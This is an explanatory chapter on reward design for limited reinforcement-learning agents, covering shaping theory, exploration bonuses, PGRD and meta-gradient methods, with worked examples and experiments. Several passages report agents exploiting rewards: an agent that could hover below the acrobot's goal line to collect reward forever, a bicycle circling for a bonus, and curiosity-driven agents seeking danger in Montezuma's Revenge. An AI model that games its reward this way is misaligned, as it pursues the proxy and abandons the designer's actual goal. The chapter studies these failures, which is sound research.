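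A designer also needs to know why the model is making errors. Bratman and colleagues, who used the same feature, point out that a negative weight keeps an agent out of dark rooms, while a positive one makes it explore places it hasn't yet modelled well. The agent should usually seek more experience if that would fix the errors, but more visits waste time if the model can't represent what happens there. The designer can't tell which is the case from the size of the error alone.

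### Swinging up an acrobot

For the last experiment, Sorg and colleagues used a standard test problem called the acrobot, a simulated arm with two links that hangs from a fixed joint. The agent applies torque at one joint and has to swing the tip up past a line one link's length above the fixed joint. The designer wants the agent to complete 50 attempts in as few steps as possible, so this time the speed of learning counts.

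The agent is a Q-learner, but the acrobot's two angles and two speeds vary continuously, so it can't keep a table with an entry for every state. Instead, it divides each of the four into k bins and combines estimates from 48 overlapping ways of grouping the bins. A smaller k speeds up learning because the agent applies each experience to more states, but it also means the agent can distinguish fewer situations.

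The objective gives −1 at every step until the tip crosses the line, so early on the agent can't tell from the objective whether the tip is getting closer. The rewards searched also included a term for the tip's height, h, which runs from −1 to 1, with the line at 0.5. The best reward was about −0.1 + h at every resolution. It improved performance at all of them except k = 2, where the agent's estimates were too crude for it to use the height.

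This experiment partly answers the worry that the designer could have changed something other than the reward. The researchers also varied k, and found that from many starting resolutions, changing the reward could help more than changing k. They did not try to improve the learning algorithm.

The reward they found would be a strange one to give a more skilful agent. It is positive whenever the tip is higher than 0.1, and the agent doesn't discount future rewards. An agent that could hold the tip just below the line would therefore collect almost 0.4 per step indefinitely, and finishing the task would end those rewards. This Q-learner does well with the reward because in 50 attempts it learns to swing higher but not to stay there.

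### Matching the reward to the limit

Sorg draws a practical rule from these experiments, which is that a designer should find out what limits the agent, consider how that limit will affect it in its environment, and design a reward to compensate. The designer's objective was the same in all the worm worlds, but the agent needed a bonus for exploring in some and a penalty for unreliable predictions in others.

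It seems that the reward should match the mistakes an agent's limit causes, because the kind of limit doesn't settle the choice of reward by itself. The recency bonus helped both a planner that couldn't look far enough ahead and one that couldn't see the worm. In both cases, the agent couldn't plan a reliable route to food and had to search for it.

An agent's mistakes can change as it learns. In *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Devidze (2024) developed a method in which a teacher who knows the optimal policy keeps revising the reward to suit the learner's current policy.

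The five experiments are weak evidence that designers can follow the rule in practice. The researchers knew each agent's limit in advance and picked features they expected to offset it. They built the worm worlds to expose those limits, and none of these worlds has more than nine squares. A designer with a large system may not know why it fails, or may not think of a feature that would help.

Bratman and colleagues studied a task where the right reward was less obvious. Their agent drove a simulated taxi, picking up a passenger at one of four places and delivering them to another. It could choose from 36 reward functions, including the recency bonus, the objective, and rewards for reaching each location. Agents that looked for a single reward did poorly, because none was much use for the whole journey. An agent that learned to switch rewards according to the situation did much better than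 ordinary planners when it had less than about 4 milliseconds per decision. But that agent had a correct model of the environment, and switching rewards no longer worked well when it had to learn the model.

Guo, Singh and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning for Reward Design to Improve Monte Carlo Tree Search*, tested the idea on a larger scale and without hand-made features. They used 25 Atari video games, with the change in game score as the objective. The agent planned with UCT, a method that samples possible futures instead of examining them all. Before each move, the agent simulated 100 futures of 100 frames each. A neural network took the last four screens as input and computed a bonus for each action, which the planner added to the objective. The researchers trained the network to raise the game score and changed nothing else about the planner.

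The bonus significantly improved the score in 18 of the 25 games. In four of them, the score was more than ten times as high. Computing the bonus increased the time per decision from about 200 milliseconds to about 300, so the researchers also gave ordinary planners slightly more than 300 milliseconds to look twice as far ahead or sample twice as many futures. The agent with the bonus beat the better of these two planners in 15 of the 18 games. In the other ten of the 25 games, planning more with the objective gave a higher average score.

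In the game Q\*bert, the player hops around a pyramid and loses a life by falling off, but the fall lasts many frames and the score doesn't change during it. When the character stood at the left edge, the network gave a negative bonus for moving left and a positive one for every other action, so the planner could avoid the fall without simulating it to the end. The bonus raised the average score from 2,706 to 47,599. Planning twice as far ahead without the bonus raised it only to 6,444. In Ms. Pac-Man, the network similarly discouraged moves that would lead to an enemy later. The network learned to compensate for the planner's short lookahead, without explicit information about this limit, because it was trained on the scores that this planner achieved.

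These results are good evidence that a reward can make up for limited planning in environments the researchers did not build for the purpose. They show less clearly whether changing the reward is the best way to do it. The network learned from up to 5,000 games or a million steps of play in each game, while the ordinary planners learned nothing from one game to the next. Some of the gain must come from that experience, and another learning method might have gained as much from it. The comparison at equal time per decision also leaves out the time spent on training.

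## Shaping rewards and exploration bonuses

A bonus like the ones in the foraging and Atari experiments can change which behaviour earns the agent the most reward. This is a risk if the designer expects the agent to become good at its task, because the agent may pursue the bonus instead. In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell described potential-based shaping, a kind of added reward that doesn't change the best behaviour. Many other bonuses do change it, usually to make the agent explore, and their designers rely on this effect fading.

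### Rewards that cancel out

In potential-based shaping, the designer gives each state s a score Φ(s), called its potential, which should be higher for more promising states. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives this on top of its ordinary reward:

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Over three steps, the discounted additions come to

$$\big[\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)\big] + \gamma\big[\gamma\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)\big] + \gamma^2\big[\gamma\Phi(s_3)-\Phi(s_2)\big] = \gamma^3\Phi(s_3)-\Phi(s_0).$$

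The agent gains each state's potential when it arrives and loses the same amount when it leaves, so the potentials of all the states between the first and last cancel. In a task that never ends, the discount shrinks the last term towards zero, provided the potentials are bounded. The added rewards then total −Φ(s₀) whatever the agent does, so they can't affect which policy is best. If its bonus had come from a potential, the simulated bicycle that went round in circles would have lost the bonus it gained on each circle.

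If the task does end, every ending needs the same potential, normally zero. Otherwise the agent might choose an ending for its potential.

By the theorem's converse, no other form of added reward based only on the agent's transitions is safe in every environment. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* warns against reading too much into this and describes other forms that are safe under extra assumptions.

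In the two-state example, suppose the designer replaces the bonus for entering M with a potential of 2 for M and 0 for everything else, without discounting. Entering M still adds 2 to the reward, but leaving it by either action now subtracts 2.

| Action | Objective reward | Reward with shaping |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Take (from S) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Go (from S to M) | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Finish (from M) | 2.5 | 0.5 |
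| Back (from M to S) | −0.5 | −2.5 |

A planner of depth 1 goes to M, because 1.5 is more than 0.5, and then finishes, because 0.5 is more than −2.5. Deeper planners do the same. Going back and returning to M would lose 1.0, which is only the penalty for two steps, so the depth-3 planner no longer moves back and forth. The designer gets 2.0 at every depth from 1 upwards.

### A potential is a first guess

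*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) showed that a Q-learner can get the same help without any added reward if the potential Φ is built into its initial Q-values. Suppose one learner starts with a table of zeros and receives the shaping rewards as well as the ordinary reward, while a second receives only the ordinary reward but starts each entry for state s at Φ(s). If both have the same experiences, every update changes their tables by the same amount. The term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) enters the first learner's update through its reward. It enters the second learner's update through the table, because the entry it looks ahead to includes Φ(s′) and the entry it corrects includes Φ(s).

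The second table therefore always equals the first plus Φ(s). Since Φ(s) is the same for every action in a state, adding it doesn't affect how a learner chooses actions if it picks the highest entry, even if it sometimes explores at random.

The potential is a first guess at the value of each state, which the robot gradually corrects from experience. The ideal guess is the true value, though a designer who knew the true values would already have solved the task. In the vacuum cleaner's flat, they are 0.81 for the bedroom, 0.9 for the hall and 1 for the kitchen. With these as potentials, the robot earns 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.81 = 0 for moving from the bedroom to the hall and 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.81 = −0.081 for staying in the bedroom. Every correct action now earns 0 and every mistake earns less, so the robot only has to look one step ahead.

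Wiewiora notes that if the starting values are guessed too low, a learner may need time exponential in the number of states and actions to reach the goal for the first time. If they are too high, the time is only polynomial, at least when actions are deterministic.

### Planners that need more than shaping

The theorem guarantees that shaping preserves the optimal policy, but a limited agent may never find that policy. Suppose the potential of M were 4 instead of 2. The best policy would still be to go and then finish. But a planner of depth 2 at M would now value finishing at 2.5 − 4 = −1.5, and going back and returning at −4.5 + 3.5 = −1.0, so it would go back every time. If it ignored the ten-step limit, it would score −5, compared with 2.0 under the plain objective. This happens because its search ends after it adds the 4 for re-entering M but before it subtracts the 4 for leaving again.

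Sorg proves a general version of this. Shaping adds γᵈΦ(s_d) − Φ(s₀) to the total reward of a d-step plan. All plans start from the same state, so only the final state's potential affects which plan is chosen. Shaping a planner's reward is therefore equivalent to using a leaf-evaluation heuristic, a much older technique in which a chess program searches a few moves ahead and scores the positions at the leaves of its search tree.

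If a planner has a correct model and examines every possible future up to its depth limit, its only fault is that it stops too early. Using the true values as potentials corrects the scores at the leaves, so the planner acts optimally and no other reward can improve on that. Large problems, however, have too many futures to examine. Sparse Sampling tries only a few random outcomes of each action, so its estimates are noisy at every level of the tree, and taking the highest of several noisy estimates tends to select one that is too high. UCT, the planner in the Atari experiments, averages over the futures it has simulated, including early ones in which it chose bad moves.

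These errors arise throughout the search, but a leaf score depends only on where a plan ends. A reward without this restriction can score two plans differently when they start and end in the same places but take different paths between them.

Sorg tested whether this matters by comparing the best potentials he could find with the best unrestricted rewards in a marble maze. He tuned both by gradient ascent on the designer's score. The maze is a 5×5 grid with eight pits and the start and goal in opposite corners. Falling into a pit sends the agent back to the start, and one in five moves goes off to the side.

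With Sparse Sampling, the unrestricted rewards did better at every planning depth tested, from 1 to 4, and always came close to optimal behaviour. Shaping became less effective as the planner looked further ahead. Even with the true values as potentials, a planner of depth 1 did better than one of depth 3, because a deeper search accumulates more sampling errors. UCT showed the same pattern in a version of the maze where moves never failed. At depth 5, potentials tuned for UCT also did better than the true values, so the most accurate potential isn't always the most useful.

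The unrestricted reward in the maze had a separate number for every combination of state, action and next state. That is enough detail to encode the best policy, so the comparison may favor this reward. Sorg's experiment with the board game Othello is fairer because both rewards used the same 64 weights, one for each square, to score the pieces on the board. The shaping reward was the change in this score after a move, and the unrestricted reward was the score after the move.

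The agent played black against a fixed opponent of the same planning depth, and both simulated 100 futures per move. At depth 2, the unrestricted reward was no better than shaping. At depth 16, it beat every version of shaping tested. At depth 32, the best results of the two approaches weren't statistically different, which Sorg attributes to simulating too few futures for such a deep search. So shaping falls short only in a fairly narrow range of depths. The practical gain was also moderate. Against the depth-2 opponent, the depth-16 agent with the unrestricted reward averaged 0.94 points per game (1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw), while a depth-2 agent with a leaf heuristic learned from self-play averaged 0.88.

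### Bonuses that wear off

Exploration bonuses deliberately change the best policy, but only while the agent still has something to learn. The simplest ones depend on n(s, a), the number of times the agent has tried action a in state s:

$$R(s,a) = R_O(s,a) + \frac{\beta}{\sqrt{n(s,a)}} \qquad\text{or}\qquad R(s,a) = R_O(s,a) + \frac{\beta}{n(s,a)+1}$$

Strehl and Littman proposed the first formula in 2008, and Kolter and Ng proposed the second in 2009. The weight β sets the strength of the bonus. With β = 0.1, the first formula gives a bonus of 0.1 after one try and 0.01 after a hundred. Unlike the recency bonus in the foraging experiments, which grows back, these bonuses keep shrinking, so the reward approaches the objective.

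Exploration bonuses give an agent a reason to gather information when its planning method doesn't. A Bayes-optimal planner keeps a probability for every environment it might be in and considers how each action could change those probabilities, but this almost always takes too much computation. A simpler agent averages the possible environments into one and plans as if that average were the true environment. It places no value on gathering information, because its plans assume that it will never learn.

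Counting tries is a crude way to measure what the agent doesn't know, since one observation can also reveal something about other places. Sorg therefore derived a bonus from the agent's beliefs:

$$\hat R(s,a) = \beta_R\,\sigma_R(s,a) + \beta_T\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_{s'}\sigma_T^2(s' \mid s,a)}$$

Here σ_R is the standard deviation of the reward for this action across the environments the agent considers possible, and σ_T is the standard deviation of the probability of reaching s′. Both measure the agent's uncertainty about the environment, not randomness in the environment itself. An agent that is certain a coin is fair gets no bonus for tossing it, even though the agent can't predict the result.

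With suitable weights, the bonus is large enough that the agent probably overestimates the value of whatever it doesn't know well, so it goes and looks. Sorg proves that, with probability at least 1 − 4δ, the agent acts within 4ε of the best policy for the true environment on all but

$$O\!\left(\frac{\sum_{s,a} C(s,a)}{\varepsilon(1-\gamma)^2}\,\ln\frac{1}{\delta}\,\ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon(1-\gamma)}\right)$$

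steps. C(s, a) is the number of tries it takes for the bonus on that action to become small, and it depends on what the agent knows at the start. An agent that knows its actions have no random effects needs at most one try of each. If the agent believes that what it learns about one action reveals nothing about any other, the bonus shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, which nearly reproduces Strehl and Littman's formula.

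The proof assumes that the agent's initial beliefs are correct, and it doesn't give the best weights for a particular task. Sorg found those weights by search, treating each type of bonus as a separate optimal reward problem.

He used two environments. The first is a chain of five states, where one action leads towards a reward of 1 at the far end and the other returns to the start for a reward of 0.2. In the second, Hunt the Wumpus, the agent explores a 4×4 cave that contains pits and a monster. It feels a breeze next to a pit and smells a stench next to the monster. It has one arrow and one life. The designer's reward is 1 for killing the monster and −0.01 for any other step.

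| Bonus | Chain: reward in 1,000 steps | Wumpus: reward per episode |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3,078 | 0.266 |
| β/(n + 1) | 3,430 | 0.293 |
| β/√n | 3,462 | 0.291 |
| Variance | 3,465 | 0.508 |

The chain figures are for agents that treated each action as unrelated to the others, so the variance bonus had no advantage over counting. In the cave, a breeze in one square changes the odds of a pit in several others, and the variance bonus takes that into account. Agents with large count bonuses did extremely badly there because they spent most of their time on safe actions, such as turning in circles, which taught them nothing. Even the variance bonus sometimes distracted the agent, which kept locating pits after it knew where the monster was.

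### Curiosity and the noisy TV

An agent built on a large neural network doesn't usually have a probability for every possible environment, and it may never see exactly the same screen twice. Many researchers therefore reward surprise, giving the agent a bonus that grows with its error in predicting the next observation. In familiar places its predictions improve and the bonus fades, so the agent moves on.

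This fails when something is unpredictable however long the agent studies it. The standard example is a "noisy TV" that switches channels at random. The agent can't learn to predict the next channel, so the bonus never fades and the agent keeps watching. Sorg's variance bonus would fade, since the agent would soon be sure that the channels were random. An agent rewarded for accurate predictions instead may sit in front of a blank wall, because the wall is easy to predict.

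A related failure occurs in *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which players rarely score and must explore a great deal. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that seek out danger in the game because it earns them a curiosity bonus, a behavior researchers call "dancing with skulls".

### Limiting the harm

One response is to extend the 1999 theorem to curiosity. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2025), in *BAMDP Shaping*, treat the agent's whole history of observations, actions and rewards as part of its state. Any bonus then becomes a reward for moving from one state of knowledge to another. They divide the value of such a state into what the agent's physical situation would be worth if it had learned nothing, and how much its information adds to the reward it can expect. Watching the noisy TV gives the agent plenty of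 information but none that helps it get more reward, so the information adds no value while the bonus stays high.

They then give potentials to histories:

$$F(h_t) = \gamma\,\phi(h_t) - \phi(h_{t-1})$$

The potential φ could be the number of different states the agent has visited. If γ = 0.99 and the agent has visited ten states, reaching an eleventh gives a shaping reward of 0.99 × 11 − 10 = 0.89, while revisiting an old one gives 0.99 × 10 − 10 = −0.1.

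Lidayan and colleagues prove that this kind of bonus never changes which learning algorithm is best. In an experiment, a system had to learn how to explore two slot machines with ten pulls, where the machines paid out with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9. A bonus of this kind helped it discover an optimal strategy.

That theorem compares learning algorithms by how well they do while they learn. Most designers care more about the policy the agent ends up with, and to cover that, the proof also requires that the potential have an upper limit and never fall. The number of states visited meets both conditions in a finite environment. A running total of the agent's surprise has no upper limit, because the noisy TV can raise it forever.

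Deep learning creates further difficulties because networks often learn from stored experiences, and the potential may itself be a network that changes during training. Changing potentials are safe if the reward adds a state's potential as it stands when the agent arrives and subtracts it as it stands when the agent leaves. Suppose the potential of M rises from 2 to 4, and the software updates the stored rewards for arriving but not those for leaving. Then the agent gains 4 for entering M and loses only 2 for leaving, so a round trip yields a net reward of 1 even after the penalties for its two steps. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* finds that recalculating both terms with the current potential avoids this, but the network then has to learn a series of slightly different tasks. The theorems do not establish how well it will learn them. Wiewiora's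 equivalence also does not automatically hold for neural networks.

These guarantees may not be worth the loss in exploration. In tests on *Montezuma's Revenge*, Forbes and colleagues found that none of three earlier methods for making a bonus safe did better than the unmodified bonus. One method subtracts the whole bonus at the end of the episode, another subtracts it after a delay, and the third fades it out over training.

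Their own method interferes less, changing the bonus only when it would alter which action is best. If an action is worse for the task by 3 points, the method lets the agent expect up to just under 3 points more in bonuses from taking it, and reduces the bonus beyond that. The agent can therefore earn more by exploring in one way than in another, which ordinary shaping rules out. This version did improve on the unmodified bonus in *Montezuma's Revenge*. The proof assumes that each action's true value is known, but in practice the method uses the agent's estimates, which are likely to be least accurate where it has not yet explored.

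Lee, Hong and Agrawal (2025), in *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint*, argue that preserving the optimal policy is the wrong aim because agents rarely reach it in practice. They aim instead for an agent that does better on the task than one trained on a hand-written reward alone. Their method, HEPO, trains two policies on shared experience. One learns only from the hand-written reward, and the other from that reward plus the task reward. When the second policy does worse on the task than the first, HEPO gives the task reward more weight.

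The 29 simulated robot tasks used to test HEPO come with carefully engineered rewards. Agents trained only on those rewards generally did better on the task than agents trained on the task reward, which is further evidence that a different reward can help. HEPO had a 62% chance of beating training on the engineered reward alone. Potential-based shaping did no better than training on the task reward alone.

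Lee and colleagues also asked twelve graduate students to write rewards for a robot arm that had to open a cabinet. Two had a sign error that rewarded the arm for moving away from the cabinet. On a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 1 is the result with the expert reward, the students' rewards scored 0.44 on their own and 0.94 with HEPO. They scored 0.00 when used for potential-based shaping.

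That result is weaker evidence against shaping than it looks, because the researchers used each hand-written reward directly as the potential, and a potential should estimate how much reward is still to come. A better potential might have worked, but the designer would have had to find one. HEPO can use the reward as written, but it requires training two policies and isn't guaranteed to reach an optimal policy.

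## Learning the reward function by gradient ascent

Sorg tried 59,319 reward functions in the Fish-or-Bait experiment, each defined by three numbers. With ten numbers, the same brute-force search would cover about 8 × 10¹⁵ combinations. Gradient ascent needs far fewer trials. It estimates how the designer's score would change if each number in the reward changed slightly, then moves all the numbers a little in the direction that raises the score. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) applied this to planners. Its method, policy gradient for reward design (PGRD), improves the reward while the agent is acting, so it doesn't need a new agent for each candidate reward.

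### Reward parameters as policy parameters

Policy gradient methods were already a standard way to train agents. They adjust the parameters of an agent's policy, such as the weights of a neural network, to increase the expected reward. Sorg and colleagues saw that these methods could also adjust a planner's reward function. Once the planner's model and planning depth are fixed, the reward function determines how it behaves, so the reward's parameters are also the parameters of a policy. The method must score the results by the designer's objective rather than the reward being adjusted.

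One obstacle is that a planner normally takes the action with the highest value. A slight change in the reward then usually has no effect, and occasionally switches the action altogether, so there is no useful derivative. PGRD makes the choice gradual by picking action a with probability

$$\mu(a) = \frac{e^{\tau Q(a)}}{\sum_b e^{\tau Q(b)}}$$

where Q(a) is the planner's value for the action and τ sets how strongly it favours the best one. If η stands for the reward's parameters, then

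$$\frac{\nabla_\eta\,\mu(a)}{\mu(a)} = \tau\Big[\nabla_\eta Q(a) - \sum_b \mu(b)\,\nabla_\eta Q(b)\Big].$$

Raising a parameter therefore makes an action more likely if it adds more to that action's value than to the average action's value.

The derivative of the planner's values follows almost the same recursion as planning itself:

$$\nabla_\eta Q_d(o,a) = \nabla_\eta R(o,a) + \gamma \sum_{o'} T(o' \mid o,a)\,\nabla_\eta Q_{d-1}(o',b^*), \qquad \nabla_\eta Q_0 = \nabla_\eta R$$

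Here o is the agent's current observation, and b* is the action the planner would choose at o′. In PGRD, the reward is a weighted sum of features, so ∇R is the list of feature values. The recursion adds up the expected feature values along the planner's best plan, discounting later ones. It holds except where two actions tie, and the planner can compute it in the same pass as the values.

Sorg and colleagues start from Q₀ = R instead of Q₀ = 0, so their depth-0 planner compares immediate rewards and has depth 1 under the definition above. The PGRD depths below follow their convention.

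### The algorithm

At each time step, the agent does the following:

1. It plans from the current observation and computes Q(a) for every action, using its model and the current reward.
2. It draws an action from the probabilities μ.
3. It takes the action and receives the objective reward r and a new observation.
4. It updates a trace: z ← βz + ∇μ(a)/μ(a).
5. It updates the reward's parameters: η ← η + α(rz − λη).
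6. It updates its memory, such as how long ago it visited each place, because the reward may depend on this.

The trace z records which parameters made recent actions more likely, and β, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly older actions fade from it. When objective reward arrives, step 5 raises the parameters that made the preceding actions more likely. The term λη pulls the parameters towards zero so that they can't grow without limit.

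In the two-state example, suppose the only parameter is the bonus η for entering M, which starts at 0, and the planner compares only immediate rewards. It assigns 0.5 to taking and −0.5 + η to going, so with τ = 1 the agent goes with probability 0.27. When it goes, the trace becomes 1 − 0.27 = 0.73. Going gives a reward of −0.5, so the first update lowers η. But with β = 0.9, the trace is still 0.66 when the agent finishes and scores 2.5. With α = 0.1 and λ = 0, the two updates together raise η by 0.128. If the agent takes instead, η falls by 0.013. On average η increases, so the agent goes more often.

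Sorg and colleagues prove that PGRD converges, typically to a local optimum, meaning a reward that no small change would improve. More exactly, the parameters approach the stable resting points of

$$\frac{d\eta}{dt} = \widetilde{\nabla}_\beta U(\eta) - \lambda\eta$$

where U is the designer's long-run average score and the first term is the estimate of its gradient that the trace provides. The estimate is close to the true gradient when β is close to 1.

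The proof assumes that the agent's model stays fixed and that, for every η, the agent and environment together settle into a single long-run pattern, wherever they started. It also assumes that PGRD never reaches a tie where the derivative doesn't exist. λ must be positive, and the step sizes α must shrink so that their sum is infinite but the sum of their squares is finite. The experiments used constant step sizes and λ = 0, and in two of the four the agent was still learning its model, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover them.

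### Cancelling out a bad model

A planner with a wrong model misjudges its actions, but a suitable reward can offset the errors exactly. Let C(o, a) be the value that the designer would like the planner to give each action, and set

$$R(o,a) = C(o,a) - \gamma \sum_{o'} T(o' \mid o,a)\,\max_{a'} C(o',a').$$

A planner that looks ahead without limit adds back exactly what this formula subtracts, so it arrives at C whatever its model T predicts.

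Suppose that in the robot vacuum's model, the hall's kitchen door leads to the bedroom and its bedroom door leads to the kitchen. With γ = 0.9, the correct values are 0.9 for the kitchen door and 0.729 for the bedroom door, and the best values inside the kitchen and bedroom are 1 and 0.81. The formula gives the kitchen door a reward of 0.9 − 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.171 and the bedroom door a reward of 0.729 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.171. Planning with its wrong model, the robot values the kitchen door at 0.171 + 0.729 = 0.9 and the bedroom door at −0.171 + 0.9 = 0.729, so it goes to the kitchen. If the model were right, the formula would give both doors a reward of 0, as the objective does.

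This needs a reward with a separate entry for every observation and action. The designer doesn't know C either, so PGRD has to find it by trial and error, which amounts to learning the policy.

### Foraging, the acrobot and Atari

Sorg and colleagues tested PGRD in the 3×3 worm grid with three dead-end corridors. They started each agent with the objective as its reward and compared agents that adapted the reward with agents that kept it.

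At depth 6, the planner could always find a route to the worm, so adapting the reward made no difference. At every lower depth it helped significantly. The experiments used two search sets. One was a table with an entry for each of the 135 combinations of agent position, worm position and action. The other had only four weights, for the objective, a constant and two recency features. With the table, agents of every depth approached the best possible rate of eating. With the four weights, agents of depth 3 to 5 reached that level faster, but agents of depth 0 to 2 never reached it. A small search set is quicker to search but may not contain a reward that is good enough for a weak planner.

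Next, they gave the agents a fixed, wrong model that left out the walls between the corridors. With the table, planners still reached the best rate, as the theory predicts, but took more than ten times as long. The depth-0 agent, which doesn't use the model, learned fastest. A reward can therefore make up for a bad model, but an agent with such a flexible reward may be better off not planning with the model.

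When the agent could see the worm only from the same square, planning helped agents that adapted a recency reward. It hurt agents that kept the designer's objective as their reward, because their model predicted worms in the wrong places.

In the acrobot task, the agents had a perfect model but couldn't look far enough ahead to choose the best action. Adapting weights on the arm's angles, speeds and height improved their performance, and a depth-6 planner did better than a depth-0 one. For at least the foraging tests, Sorg and colleagues report each agent's results with the step size and β that worked best for it, so a designer who had to choose these settings in advance might gain less.

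Guo and colleagues used PGRD to train the neural network that supplied bonuses to their Atari planner. UCT estimates an action's value by averaging over the simulated futures that begin with that action, so a reward h steps into one of n such futures adds γʰ/n times its size to the estimate, where γ is the discount factor. If 25 futures begin with a move to the left and γ = 0.99, a bonus ten steps into one of them adds 0.036 times its size to the estimated value of moving left. PGRD passes derivatives back through these weights into the network.

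At this scale, the original PGRD's gradient estimates could be so noisy that the network's weights diverged. Guo and colleagues reduced the noise by subtracting the running average of the objective reward from each new reward, so that only better-than-average results strengthen the actions before them. They chose the learning rate by its results on *Ms. Pac-Man* and *Q\*bert*, so the gains in those two games are slightly weaker evidence than the gains in the others.

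### The cost of the search

An agent that adjusts its reward uses computation that it could have spent on planning. Bratman and colleagues count this cost in their definition of strong mitigation. Let A_x be an ordinary planner with settings x, such as its depth and number of simulations, and let C + A_x be the same planner with a component C that adjusts its reward. Strong mitigation holds at a computing limit k if

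$$\max_{x:\ \mathrm{cost}(C + A_x)\,\le\,k} V(C + A_x) \;>\; \max_{x:\ \mathrm{cost}(A_x)\,\le\,k} V(A_x).$$

Each side uses the best settings it can afford, so the agent on the left usually has to plan less.

Either PGRD or a bandit algorithm can serve as C. A bandit algorithm chooses repeatedly among a fixed set of options while learning how well each one performs. Bratman and colleagues gave their bandit algorithms 125 reward functions as options. A quick trial of a reward function can be misleading, because the agent needs time to act on it and may start in a bad position left by the previous one. An algorithm called AtEase therefore keeps each reward function for a while before evaluating it. With high probability, it eventually does almost as well as an agent that used the best of the reward functions from the start. The number of steps it needs is polynomial in the time a reward function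 takes to produce its typical results.

Bratman and colleagues first tested strong mitigation in a 5×3 foraging grid, which is too small to settle the objection, but adjusting the reward also helped in larger environments. In a bigger foraging grid with pits, agents with a correct model did better by adjusting their reward when they had less than about 8 milliseconds per decision. When the grid also had dark rooms that the model couldn't represent, PGRD gave a significant advantage below about 2 milliseconds per decision.

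In these cases, the objection about extra computation fails when limits are tight and holds when they are loose. In Othello, adjusting the reward beat planning alone with equal time per move, but this result is harder to interpret because only the agents that adjusted their reward learned over the 30,000 games of each trial. An ordinary planner that used the extra time to learn how to evaluate board positions might have closed the gap.

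### From planners to learners

Changing the reward changes a planner's behaviour immediately, but it affects a Q-learner's behaviour only through the updates the learner makes afterwards. To improve a learner's reward by gradient ascent, the designer has to differentiate through those updates, producing a meta-gradient.

Dabney and Barto (2010), in *Gradient Ascent Critic Optimization*, did this for SARSA, a close relative of Q-learning. Their program recorded an agent's whole lifetime, then worked backwards through it to calculate how each reward had changed the later Q-values, the actions and finally the fitness. In a grid with three rooms, the program took 25 rounds to turn a random reward into one that matched a shaping reward built from the optimal values. In the Hungry-Thirsty world, it took more than 100 rounds but only minutes of computing, and the result was almost as good as the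 best reward found by exhaustive search. If an agent achieved no fitness in its lifetime, there was no gradient to follow, so the program changed the reward partly at random.

Using the optimal values directly as rewards did no better than using random negative numbers. The agent apparently found a loop of high-value states and stayed in it instead of going to the goal. Potential-based shaping avoids such loops.

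Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, extended meta-gradients to agents with large neural networks. The agent's policy has parameters θ. It learns from the objective reward plus λ times a bonus r_η(s, a), which comes from another network with parameters η. After each batch of experience, the program makes two updates:

$$\theta' = \theta + \alpha\,\nabla_\theta J_{\text{obj}+\text{bonus}}(\theta) \qquad \text{(inner)}$$

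$$\eta' = \eta + \beta\,\nabla_\eta J_{\text{obj}}(\theta') \qquad \text{(outer)}$$

J is the expected return under the policy, counting either both rewards or only the objective, and β is now the outer loop's step size. The bonus doesn't appear in J_obj. It affects the objective only by changing θ′, so the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\eta J_{\text{obj}}(\theta') = \nabla_{\theta'} J_{\text{obj}}(\theta')\;\nabla_\eta \theta'.$$

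The factor on the left is the direction in which the policy should move to improve the objective. The factor on the right is the effect of the bonus on the policy, and for an action a_t taken in state s_t it is

$$\nabla_\eta \theta' = \alpha\lambda \sum_{i \ge t} \gamma^{\,i-t}\,\nabla_\eta r_\eta(s_i,a_i)\;\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t).$$

The two-state example shows one full step. Let the probability of going from S to M be 1/(1 + e^−θ), which is 0.5 when θ = 0. The bonus η for entering M starts at 0, with λ = 1, α = 0.1 and no discounting. Suppose the agent goes to M and then finishes, which scores 2.0.

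- The derivative of the log-probability of going is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the inner update gives θ′ = 0.1 × (2.0 + 0) × 0.5 = 0.1. The agent will now go with probability 0.525.
- Each extra unit of bonus would have added 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 to θ′.
- The derivative of the objective with respect to θ′ is about 2.0 × (0.525 × 0.475) / 0.5 = 1.0. The division by 0.5 corrects for reusing an episode that the old policy produced.
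- Multiplying the two derivatives gives 0.05, so an outer step size of 1 raises the bonus from 0 to 0.05.

If the agent had taken the immediate reward instead, it would not have received the bonus, so the derivative of θ′ with respect to η would have been 0 and the bonus would have stayed the same.

Zheng and colleagues first tested the method on 15 Atari games, adding it to a standard policy gradient algorithm. It improved the score in all 15, and by more than 10% in nine. A constant bonus for staying alive did better than the method in only two games. But they tried up to 24 settings of the new method on each game and reported the best, while the original algorithm kept its default settings, so the reported gains probably overstate the method's benefit.

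The test on five simulated robots is fairer because they didn't tune the method for each robot. To make the task harder, they delivered the accumulated objective reward only every 20 steps. The learned bonus significantly improved performance for four robots and reduced it for the fifth, a four-legged robot called Ant. They then trained the policies on the learned bonus alone. This worked about as well as using both the bonus and the objective reward for three robots, worse for one and better for one. The bonus network had evidently learned enough from the objective reward to replace it.

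These comparisons give each agent the same number of steps, but not the same computing time, so they don't show strong mitigation. The method needs no additional experience, but it needs two more networks, one for the bonus and one to predict the objective return.

The method is also short-sighted, because it evaluates a bonus by the policy that results from a single inner update. A bonus for exploring may lower the score at first and raise it thousands of updates later, and this gradient doesn't account for the later gain. Differentiating through more updates would help, but the program would have to store the intermediate steps, so memory use would grow with the number of updates.

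### Rewards learned over whole lifetimes

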